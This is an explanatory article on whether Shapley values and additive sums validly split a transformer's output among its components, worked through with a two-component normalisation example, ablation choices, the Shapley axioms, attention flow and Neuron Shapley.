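# Do Shapley values and additive sums validly decompose a neural network's output across its components?

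## What does it mean to divide a network's output among its components?

Component attribution means stating how much each internal part of a neural network contributed to one of its outputs. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, and much of the recent work concerns language models. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) gave a language model the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and asked which parts of the model raised its score for "Italy". They found several kinds. Some parts responded to the Colosseum and raised the scores of things associated with it, including Rome. Others responded to the word "country" and raised the scores of countries in general. Most of these parts could not have produced the answer alone, but their outputs added up to favor "Italy".

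In that account, "added up" is accurate only if the score is a sum with one term per part and each term measures what its part did. Whether either condition holds depends on how the network computes the score.

### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. From then on, it keeps a running vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back.

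Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and a head moves information between positions. At position i it outputs

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ M

where xⱼ is the stream at an earlier position (or at i itself), aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to that position, and M is a matrix that the head learned in training. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the block's neurons, and the block's output is the sum, over neurons, of each activation times that neuron's own output vector. So one can go down to single neurons and still have things that add vectors to the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in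 Language Models*, use the word "component" for anything that does this, at whatever grain: a whole attention layer, a head, an MLP block, a neuron, even the embedding.

After the last layer, the stream at the final position is

x = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

There is nothing approximate about this. Every component added a vector, and x is the total.

The model does not turn x directly into scores, however. It first normalises x. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation now called LayerNorm to make training faster and steadier, and Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper variant without the centring step. For a vector x of n numbers with mean μ, the two formulas are

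LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β, where σ² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ²)

The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The vectors γ, β and g are learned in training and stay the same for every input, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Implementations of RMSNorm usually include an ε too. Most of these operations don't interfere with writing the output as a sum. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the centring, γ and β can be folded into neighbouring weights, which leaves only the division.

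The model computes a single divisor, the normalisation scale, from the whole stream vector. Any component that changes the vector's length therefore changes the divisor for every other component's output. Doubling the whole vector leaves the normalised vector unchanged, because RMS(2x) = 2 RMS(x) and the factor of 2 cancels.

Next the model multiplies the normalised stream by an output matrix, the unembedding, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The match between the stream and a token's direction is that token's logit, z. Softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

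pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With two tokens, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 102 and 101. A logit therefore has no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) remark in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Only differences between logits have a meaning in terms of probability, because zᵢ − zⱼ equals log(pᵢ/pⱼ). *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this identity as the reason for studying the logit difference between two tokens rather than a single logit. Other researchers subtract the average logit first.

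The logit is not a linear function of the summed layer outputs, because normalisation divides that sum by its own length. This step is easy to overlook. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, writes the model's output as the softmax of the normalised stream times the unembedding, but shortly afterwards calls the logit a linear function of the summed layer outputs. Elhage and colleagues are more open about ignoring layer normalisation, and explain that it can be merged into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". That is correct, but the scaling depends on the input, so merging it does not make the function linear.

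### Taking a component out

To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with something uninformative and see what changes. They can't simply remove a head from a transformer, because the later layers need some vector in its place. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on one other input.

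One then has to decide what happens downstream. If the model recomputes everything after the ablated component, the change in the output is the component's *total effect*. It includes whatever later components did with the missing information. If one instead lets the whole model run as usual and takes the component's vector out of the final stream only, leaving all later components' outputs as they were, the change is the *direct effect*. Baroni and colleagues define the contribution of a component with output c to a final stream r this way, as

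Norm(r) W − Norm(r − c) W

where W is the unembedding. The normalisation in the second term uses the scale of the reduced stream. Usage varies on this point. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, and Rushing and Nanda also speak of direct effects, but they compute them with the scale held at its value in the ordinary run. The recomputed version is the one that corresponds to taking the vector out, and "direct effect" has that meaning in what follows.

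A component can have a direct effect on a network's output but no total effect. McGrath and colleagues show this with the model y = x + f, where x is a component that copies the input u, and f is a later component that takes both x and u as inputs. The component f outputs zero when x equals u and outputs u otherwise. In the intact model, y = u, and all of it comes from x. Setting x to zero while holding f fixed reduces the output to zero, a direct effect of −u. If f is allowed to change when x is set to zero, it outputs u, so y is still u and the total effect is zero.

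Real models do something similar, though less neatly. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Changes later in the network make up the other 0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair. The head's contribution can reasonably be given as 0.5, its direct effect, or 0.2, the effect of ablating it, and someone asking for the contribution may not realise there is a choice.

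### What "0.6" might mean

Suppose someone reports that head H contributed 0.6 to a logit. This could be an accounting claim that the logit is a sum of numbers, one per component, and H's number is 0.6. It could be a causal claim that the logit would have been 0.6 lower without H. Or it could be a fairness claim that the components produced the logit jointly and H's fair share of it is 0.6.

A researcher can use both the accounting and the causal measurement. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies both to the attention heads of a model of a puzzle in which digits go into rows, columns and boxes. It projects a head's output onto the logits, which shows that the head lowers the logits of digits already present in its part of the grid. It then mean-ablates such heads. For a head that specialises in columns 4 to 6, the resulting suppression gap is 1.426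 logits on target, against −0.170 in the control. The two results are consistent, but the methods measure different things, so the agreement is a finding about those particular heads.

There is a class of cases in which the agreement is guaranteed. Write v(S) for the output when only the components in the set S are present, so that v(∅) is the output with none of them. Game theorists call such a rule a payoff function. Now suppose that each component i adds a fixed amount cᵢ no matter what else is present:

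v(S) = v(∅) + sum of cᵢ over the components i in S.

In this additive game, component i adds cᵢ to the output whatever order the components are added in. The amounts cᵢ sum to the full output minus v(∅), and each cᵢ is exactly how much the output falls when i is removed from the full set. Giving each component its cᵢ is also fair, because there is no joint surplus to divide and nothing in the payoff function would justify moving credit from one component to another.

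Without additivity, the heads' removal effects may not match their fair shares or sum to the output, even in simple cases. Suppose a logit is 1 if two heads are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either head lowers the logit by 1, so the removal effects sum to 2, although the logit is only 1. If the logit is instead 1 when at least one head is present, removing either head alone changes nothing, and the removal effects sum to 0. The heads are interchangeable in both cases, so a split of 1/2 each seems fair, and it sums to 1. But removing a head doesn't change the logit by 1/2 in either case. The fair split is also the same for both mechanisms, even though each head is indispensable in the first and redundant in the second.

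McGrath and colleagues encounter the same difficulty in their experiments. When a later layer takes over from an ablated one, they ask whether the responsible component is the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the circuitry that compensates for its removal. They leave the question open and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation may help.

A transformer's residual stream is a sum, but that does not give us an additive game. The sum describes a single run with every component present. In an additive game, each component must contribute the same amount whichever others are present, across all 2ⁿ combinations of n components. Elhage and colleagues do call attention heads "independent and additive", but they mean heads within a single layer. A head in layer 10 reads a stream that includes the outputs of layers 1 to 9, so removing something in layer 3 will generally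 change what that head writes. Even if no component responded to another, the final division by the normalisation scale would still make each one's contribution depend on the others.

### When a split counts as valid

Each of these claims needs a different kind of check. The simplest is *completeness*, which requires the contributions to sum to the output minus its baseline value (its value in a chosen reference state). An accounting claim must pass this check, but it is easy to pass, because one can make any list of contributions complete by setting the last one to whatever remains. If the output is 0.6, the baseline is 0 and there are two components, then (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (10, −9.4) are all complete.

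A causal claim must show *agreement with interventions*. If a method credits H with 0.6, removing H should lower the output by about 0.6, and the claim should specify whether this is the direct or the total effect and what replaces H. Completeness does not guarantee this agreement. SHAP, which builds on Shapley values from game theory, and Integrated Gradients both produce contributions that sum correctly by design. But Ferrando and colleagues, citing a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and co-workers, list both as provably unreliable, in realistic settings, for predicting how a model would behave if its input were different. The proof concerns credit for inputs, not components, but it shows that contributions can sum correctly and still mislead about the effects of a change.

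The remaining test is *stability under arbitrary choices*. A component's contribution should not change much because of an arbitrary decision in how it is measured. The choice of ablation method is a common source of instability. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model in which only the final normalisation comes after that head. Zero, mean and resample ablation gave visibly different results for the same head. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even where the head's own output had favoured that token. Ferrando and colleagues add that zero ablation can push a model's activations far from their normal values, which makes the measurement hard to interpret.

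A result can depend on a choice without being defective, though. Mean ablation measures what a head did on this prompt beyond what it does on average, while zero ablation measures the effect of its whole output, so the two results need not match. The problem arises when a paper reports one number without saying what it measures. Checking for dependence on arbitrary choices matters most for fairness claims, because no experiment can show that a share is fair. The case for a share has to rest on principles, such as the axioms behind the Shapley value, and on the share not depending on any choice those principles leave open.

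### Two components and one logit

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Let the stream have two coordinates. Component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4), and neither takes input from the other. The logit is the first coordinate of the stream divided by the stream's length. This is a simplified RMSNorm. As Zhang and Sennrich note, length and RMS differ only by a factor of √n, here √2, which would rescale the results without changing the problem. An empty stream gives a logit of 0, as it would in a real model, where ε keeps the division defined.

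| Components present | Stream | Length | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A only | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| B only | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 |

With both components present the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. How much of that is due to A, and how much to B?

Giving A the whole 0.6 seems reasonable because B writes nothing in the direction that the logit measures. Perhaps, though, A should receive more than 0.6 and B a negative amount, because A alone produces a logit of 1 and adding B lowers it to 0.6. Measuring the effect of removing each component does not settle the question. Removing A lowers the logit by 0.6 and removing B raises it by 0.4, which gives credits of 0.6 and −0.4. These sum to 0.2, but the logit to be explained is 0.6.

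## What do Shapley's axioms guarantee?

The Shapley value splits the 0.6 between A and B by giving A 0.8 and B −0.2. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns by working together. His cooperative games consist of a set N of n players and a payoff function v. Here the players are the network's components. Game theorists set v(∅), the payoff with no players, to 0. If a network has a nonzero output when all its components are absent, we first subtract that output from every payoff.

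When player i joins a set S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of i's marginal contributions over all n! orders in which the players can join:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where π runs over the orders and P is the set of players that come before i in π. A counting argument turns this into a sum over subsets, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. The players before i are exactly the set S in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the orders, because the members of S can arrive in any order among themselves and so can the players who come after i. Collecting the equal terms gives

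φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over the subsets that do not contain i. The subset form has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each player. The order form is better suited to estimation, because one can average over a random sample of orders.

With two components there are only two orders, and the payoffs are the logits from the earlier table: v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 0.6.

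| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | −0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | −0.2 |

B gets negative credit because it lengthens the stream and so increases the divisor. The two values sum to 0.6, so the split is complete, but neither value equals the effect of removing that component. A's 0.8 is the average of what A adds to an empty stream and what it adds to a stream that already contains B.

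### Four axioms and one formula

Why average over orders at all? The usual justification is a theorem. Suppose one wants a rule that assigns credit in every game, and that the rule has to satisfy four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the players' credits sum to v(N).
- *Symmetry*: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them get equal credit.
- *Null player*: a player whose marginal contribution to every set is 0 gets 0.
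- *Additivity*: for two games v and w with the same players, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. It satisfies efficiency because the marginal contributions in any one order sum to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages over all orders do too.

The uniqueness half of the proof breaks a game down into very simple games. For a nonempty set T of players, the unanimity game u_T has value 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players in this game, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each gets 1/|T|. If the value is c instead of 1, each gets c/|T|. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, and every payoff function v with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Additivity then fixes every player's credit in v.

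In the example, v = 1·u_A + 0·u_B − 0.4·u_AB. The weight on u_AB is what A and B produce together minus what each produces alone, 0.6 − 1 − 0 = −0.4. A gets 1 from u_A and −0.2 from u_AB, and B gets −0.2 from u_AB. So the Shapley value gives each component what it produces alone and divides the interaction equally between them.

Without additivity, the axioms would not single out the Shapley value. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that one could then give the null players nothing and split the payoff equally among everyone else. That rule would give A and B 0.3 each. It satisfies the other three axioms but fails additivity, because it gives A a total of 0.8 when applied separately to u_A and −0.4·u_AB, but only 0.3 when applied to their sum. Kumar and colleagues also quote the game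 theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". A fair allocation does not obviously have to respect the addition of games, since the sum of two games may not mean anything.

There are two ways to soften this objection. First, the axioms don't have to hold for every conceivable game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that to get the Shapley value of a particular game v, it's enough to apply them to v's subgames and to the games built from those by adding and subtracting. A subgame is the same game with some players permanently absent, which for a network means the same network with some components ablated. A researcher already has reason to consider these games.

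The other comes from H. Peyton Young, who showed in 1985 that a condition on marginal contributions can replace additivity. If a player's marginal contributions in one game are all at least as large as in another, its credit must be at least as large too. This condition is easier to defend than additivity. In a second game with v(A) = 1, v(B) = 5 and v(AB) = 5.6, A adds 1 or 0.6, as before. The equal split would raise A's credit from 0.3 to 2.8 only because B produces more, while the Shapley value leaves A's credit at 0.8.

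### Adding games is different from adding components

The additivity axiom describes what happens to players' credits when one adds the payoffs of two games with the same players. It does not require the players' contributions to add up within a single game. For example, the A and B game is not additive, since 1 + 0 is not 0.6, but the Shapley value still applies to it.

SHAP produces a linear explanation, with one number per player, but this doesn't require the payoff function to be linear. Sarpong and Commey explain that the regression behind SHAP returns the exact Shapley values for any payoff function, provided that it includes every subset of players. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, confuse the two kinds of linearity when they describe SHAP as a kind of Shapley value that assumes linear contributions and so restricts the possible payoff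 functions.

The axiom does make interpretability work more convenient, because Shapley values can be subtracted and averaged. Suppose a second token's logit is the second coordinate of the stream divided by the stream's length. It is 0 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 0.8 with both, so its Shapley values are −0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Subtracting these from the first token's values splits the logit difference between the two tokens, giving A 0.8 − (−0.1) = 0.9 and B −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1. Computing the values directly from the difference game gives the same numbers. Similarly, the Shapley values for an average over many prompts are the averages of the values for each prompt. Both facts hold for every network, however its components interact, so neither provides any information about a particular network.

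Completeness has the same limitation. The Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅) for any payoff function, including a nonsensical one. If we change v(A) from 1 to 100 and keep the other payoffs, A gets 50.3 and B gets −49.7, which still sum to 0.6. Since Shapley values are always complete, their completeness is no evidence that the split describes the mechanism.

Shapley values are better understood as an approximation. The regression that Sarpong and Commey describe finds the additive game closest to v, which must match v exactly on the empty set and the full set and minimise a weighted squared error on everything in between. For A and B, the closest additive game predicts a logit of 0.8 for A alone and −0.2 for B alone. The actual logits are 1 and 0, so both predictions are off by 0.2. Every game has a closest additive game, but the fit can be bad, and the Shapley values don't measure the error.

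Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. A game with 12 players has 4,095 payoffs besides v(∅), and the Shapley value reduces them to 12 numbers, so some very different games must share the same values. The two-head cases described earlier are the simplest instance, because each head gets 1/2 whether the logit requires both heads or at least one.

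Li and colleagues prove that, with three or more players, a game can be changed so that every Shapley value stays the same but the best order for adding players changes. The best order is the one that gives the largest total payoff, summed over the steps as the players join. Li and colleagues also give two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible order, but when the two games are added together, the Shapley ranking of the sum is the worst possible order. This should concern anyone who averages credits over prompts and then keeps the top-ranked heads. However, the payoffs in the example are arbitrary numbers found by random search, and how often trained networks behave like this is an open question.

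### What the analyst has to choose

The uniqueness theorem takes the set of players and the payoff function as given. Whoever applies the theorem has to choose both, and choosing the payoff function includes deciding what it means for a player to be absent.

A component's Shapley value can depend on how the rest of the network is divided into players. For example, if a logit is 1 when an attention head and an MLP block are both present and 0 otherwise, the head and the block each get 1/2. If the block is instead counted as two players, each containing half of its neurons, and the logit requires both halves, then each of the three players gets 1/3. The head's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the block's total rises to 2/3, although the model is the same. If the block had 99 neurons, all of them required, and each counted as a player, the head would get 1/100.

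The A and B example shows a milder version. If we count B's (0, 4) as two components that write (0, 2) each, A joins first, second or third with equal probability and adds 1, 3/√13 ≈ 0.832 or 0.6. Its Shapley value rises from 0.8 to about 0.811. Kumar and colleagues found the same dependence for input features. Adding an exact copy of feature B to the list of players raises the weight on what A adds after B's information is available from 1/2 to 2/3, which generally changes A's credit.

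All of these cases arise from the symmetry axiom, which treats players as equals, so the values depend on what counts as one player. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention as an advantage that one can easily redefine a player as a group of tokens, but the group's Shapley value will generally differ from the sum of its members' values. The grouping makes no difference only in special cases, such as additive games. A transformer's components can be grouped in several natural ways (layers, heads, neurons), and the axioms provide no reason to prefer one.

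The payoff matters just as much, as attention flow illustrates. Abnar and Zuidema proposed this method in 2020. It builds a graph with a node for each token position in each layer, uses the attention weights as the capacities of the connections, and computes the maximum total flow through the graph. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the flow out of each node is its Shapley value, provided that the players all come from the same layer.

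The payoff in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game is the total flow through the players that are present, not a logit, a probability or any other model output. They compute the flow once, for the whole graph, and blocking a node subtracts that node's outflow. Nodes in the same layer are not connected to one another, so the other outflows stay the same. This makes the game additive by construction, and in an additive game each player's Shapley value is the amount it adds. Any list of numbers can be made into Shapley values this way, by defining a game in which each player adds its own number. The theorem is correct once the flow is fixed, but it does not show how tokens or components produce the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this when they write that the total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct.

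Their negative results also depend on the choice of game. They argue that raw attention weights are not the Shapley values of any game, but the proof assumes that when a token is absent, the other tokens receive the attention it would have received. They make no such adjustment for attention flow. They also claim that leave-one-out values (the drop in payoff when one player is missing) cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Their own flow game is a counterexample, because removing a node lowers the total by exactly its Shapley value.

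In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) also found that the maximum flow is often not unique. If two nodes can each send one unit into a channel that holds only one unit, the maximum flow is 1, but the whole unit could come from either node. The outflows are then ambiguous, so they conclude that the 2021 attributions are not well defined. They add a penalty term that makes the solution unique and prove that the resulting outflows are Shapley values. In some versions they also set the capacities with gradients of the model's output, so the attributions depend indirectly on the prediction. But they define the payoff of a set as the sum of its members' outflows, so the game is again additive by definition, and the resulting values still don't decompose the output.

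Even with the players fixed and a logit as the payoff, the result depends on what replaces an absent component. Suppose B writes (0, 4) on every input, while A writes (3, 0) on half of them and (−3, 0) on the rest. B's average is then (0, 4) and A's is (0, 0). Under mean ablation, removing B changes nothing, so B is a null player and gets 0, while A gets the whole 0.6. Under zero ablation, A got 0.8 and B got −0.2. All four axioms hold in both cases. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example for inputs, using the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit because it is the only one that changed. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions.

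Each set must also have a fixed payoff, but a language model that samples its text can produce different payoffs for the same set. *llmSHAP* (2025), a method for crediting the parts of a prompt, stores the model's answer for each subset and reuses it, so the axioms hold exactly. One of its faster variants looks only at a sliding window of the prompt. This defines a different game, and the resulting credits violate efficiency and symmetry.

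### Do the objections about input features apply to components?

Critics of Shapley values in machine learning have mostly considered input features, such as a loan applicant's income. Kumar and colleagues begin with the problem of how to treat missing features. One option is to average the model's output over realistic inputs that share the known features. This can give credit to a feature the model never uses, if it correlates with one the model does use. The other option is to fill in the missing features without regard to the known ones. A feature the model ignores then always gets 0, but the model has to process impossible inputs. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, most of the filled-in values will break that rule. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-workers, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on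 the artificial ones, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

The first half of this dilemma largely disappears for components, because researchers can set a component's output directly instead of inferring from correlations. A component that makes no difference under any combination of ablations is a null player and gets 0. The second half remains and may be worse. When a component joins in a random order, half of the others are missing on average, so much of the weight goes to internal states that no text would produce. In the example, the stream (3, 0) supplies 0.5 of A's 0.8, but if B writes (0, 4) on every input, that stream never occurs in normal use.

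To address the problem of redundant features, Frye and colleagues give up symmetry and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for causal knowledge a significant limitation of this approach. The limitation is smaller for components, because the architecture determines which layers feed which. But restricting the orders does not help with heads in the same layer, or with A and B, because they don't feed each other.

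Another objection is that Shapley values ignore the relative sizes of the factors in a product. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero, every feature gets 1/d of the output, whatever its value. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. The same happens with any group of components that produce an output only jointly. A defender can reply that the equal split is correct, because setting either factor to its average makes the product 0, so the larger factor should not get more credit. But then the Shapley value does not measure how large a component's output was, although people often read it as if it did.

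Kumar and colleagues also question how people can act on Shapley values. In a model with one input and the formula 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, someone with x = 1 gets a Shapley value of 2. Because the value is positive, that person might try to raise their score by increasing x, but any increase lowers it. A researcher who amplifies a network's attention head because its Shapley value is positive could make the same mistake.

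In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticize Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped, and irrelevant otherwise. Their example is a classifier with three binary features that returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), it returns 0. Fixing x₁ and x₂ is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee this output, so x₃ is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0.

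The 1/8 comes from the payoff function, which is the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the known features. When no features are known, the average is 1/2. Learning that x₃ = 1 raises it to 3/4, because x₃ matters whenever x₁ = 0. So although x₃ is irrelevant to the prediction for this input, it is not a null player in this game, and the axioms hold.

Such conflicts are common in small logical functions. Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four binary variables. In 99.67% of them, some irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value for at least one input. In about 62%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. They also trained decision trees on six datasets, and for three, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones on more than half of the inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions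 with such conflicts exist for any number of variables.

Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that they measure something other than relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and rejects it, arguing that a value of 0 for a feature of paramount importance would mislead people whatever the number means. That is a fair warning about how people use the scores, but it doesn't show that the two measure the same thing. The critics have since turned partly to correcting the scores. *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024) places the fault in the theoretical foundations of SHAP scores and upholds the importance of Shapley values in general. A later version, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), proposes a new definition that avoids all the known bad cases. Marques-Silva was still presenting corrections in July 2026, in the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability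 by Feature Attribution* (2026).

For components, the objection applies in a weaker form. Suppose that a model predicts a token whenever its logit exceeds 0.5. The logit is 0 without component A, 1 with A but not B, and 0.6 with both. The prediction depends only on A, so B is logically irrelevant to it, but B's Shapley value is −0.2. Someone looking for the smallest set of components that guarantees the prediction should ignore B, but someone explaining the logit can't, because B lowers it from 1 to 0.6.

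## How are Shapley values computed for neurons, heads and layers?

The formula for the Shapley value uses the payoff of every subset of components. A network with n components has 2ⁿ subsets, so an exact calculation needs 2ⁿ evaluations, each with a different set of components ablated. The A and B example needs four. The base version of the language model BERT has 144 attention heads, which makes about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. The image classifier Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in an image. The number of subsets of these filters has more than 5,000 digits. Researchers therefore have to estimate Shapley values except in very small games.

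### Sampling orders

A component's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of the components, so a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate. For each sampled order, the procedure starts with the intact network, ablates the components one after another, and records the payoff at the start and after each ablation. The drop at each step is the ablated component's marginal contribution to the components still present. With n components, one order takes n + 1 evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for every component.

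In the example, A's contribution in a single order is either 1 or 0.6. Its average over M random orders has a standard error of 0.2/√M, which is 0.02 for 100 orders. A completeness check cannot detect this sampling error, because the contributions from any single order are already complete.

Plain sampling is still too slow for large networks. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made it feasible with two shortcuts. One is truncation. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks the network, and removing more hardly changes its accuracy. The algorithm therefore stops once the payoff falls below a threshold and records a contribution of 0 for every filter not yet removed. These are the filters that join first in the order, when few others are present. Truncation saves more than 90% of the evaluations, but it relies on small sets having a negligible payoff. It would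 give wrong values in the A and B example, where A alone produces a higher logit than A and B together.

The other shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which slot machines are worth trying again. Suppose one wants only the k components with the largest values. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each component and compares it with the current k-th largest value. If the interval lies entirely above or below that value, the component is settled and the algorithm stops sampling it. It continues with the undecided components until none are left. After t samples of a component's contribution, the estimate is within

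√(2 ln(2/δ) s² / t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Here s² is the variance of the sampled contributions and R is the size of the range they can take.

Ghorbani and Zou compared this algorithm with plain sampling on SqueezeNet, a smaller image network with 2,976 filters. The bandit version needed 8.7% as many samples on average, and its values correlated closely with those from plain sampling (R² of 0.975, rank correlation of 0.988).

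### Neuron Shapley

In Ghorbani and Zou's main experiment, the players were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 and the payoff was accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories. Each order used a fresh batch of 128 images, which does not bias the estimate because Shapley values are additive. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over validation images. They call this zeroing out, but they chose the mean because actual zeros would change the average signal that reaches later layers.

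Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters changed nothing. With the top 30 gone, the network did no better than chance. Ranking filters by neuron conductance, a gradient-based measure, required removing about twice as many for a similar effect. Removing the filters with the highest values for a single category reduced accuracy on that category more than removing filters chosen by the size of their weights, the size of their outputs or the effect of removing each one alone.

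Removing filters with negative Shapley values can improve a network. A SqueezeNet trained to classify gender from photographs was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a test set balanced by race and gender. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on that test set as the payoff and removed the filters with the most negative values, which raised the network's accuracy for Black women to 81.9%.

They write that the values sum to V(N), the performance of the full network, but their formula gives V(N) − V(∅), where V(∅) is the performance with every component removed. For Inception-v3 the difference is small, since guessing among a thousand categories is right about 0.1% of the time. For the gender classifier it is large, because the original test set is split about 60 to 40 and a broken network that always gives the same answer still scores around 60% or 40%. The values should then sum to about 38 or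 58 points, although the intact network scores 98%. Truncation has a similar effect, because the contributions in each order sum only to the drop in performance before the algorithm stops.

The removal tests are good evidence that the ranking finds important filters. But they use only the order of the filters, so they provide no evidence that the shares are the right size. Doubling the ten largest shares, for example, would not change any result.

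Judging by other numbers from the study, the sizes of the shares seem to be a poor guide to the effects of removal. The exact shares would sum to about 74 points, so a random tenth of the filters would account for 7.4 points on average, but removing a random tenth destroys nearly all of the accuracy. This mismatch could occur even if the shares were exact Shapley values, because the filters interact so strongly that no additive game fits them well.

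The sampling was probably also too imprecise to measure an ordinary filter's share. The average share is 0.74/17,216, or about 0.00004, while the algorithm's tolerance was 0.0001. Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 iterations and about 4.5 × 10⁷ forward passes, though 3,000 orders with at most 1,500 or so removals each would need only a tenth as many passes. With their settings (δ = 0.1, R = 1), the second term of the error bound is about 0.0023 after 3,000 samples and 0.00023 after 30,000, and even the smaller value is about five times the average share. They point out that the bound is pessimistic, and their aim was to find the top 100 filters.

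### Attention heads and accuracy

Held and Yang (*Shapley Head Pruning*, 2022) applied the method to XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 attention heads. They trained it on English data for two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and labelling parts of speech. They asked which heads hurt its performance in other languages. They removed a head by multiplying its output by zero. The payoff is accuracy on 512 examples in one language, minus the accuracy with all heads removed, so v(∅) is 0.

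They truncated differently, stopping each order when fewer than half of the heads remained. They said this was meant to bias the estimates towards a head's effect when most of the network is present. This effect is sensible to measure, but the result is no longer the Shapley value, which gives small sets of heads as much weight as large ones. In the extreme case, counting only removals from the full network would give A and B their removal effects, 0.6 and −0.4, which do not sum to the logit.

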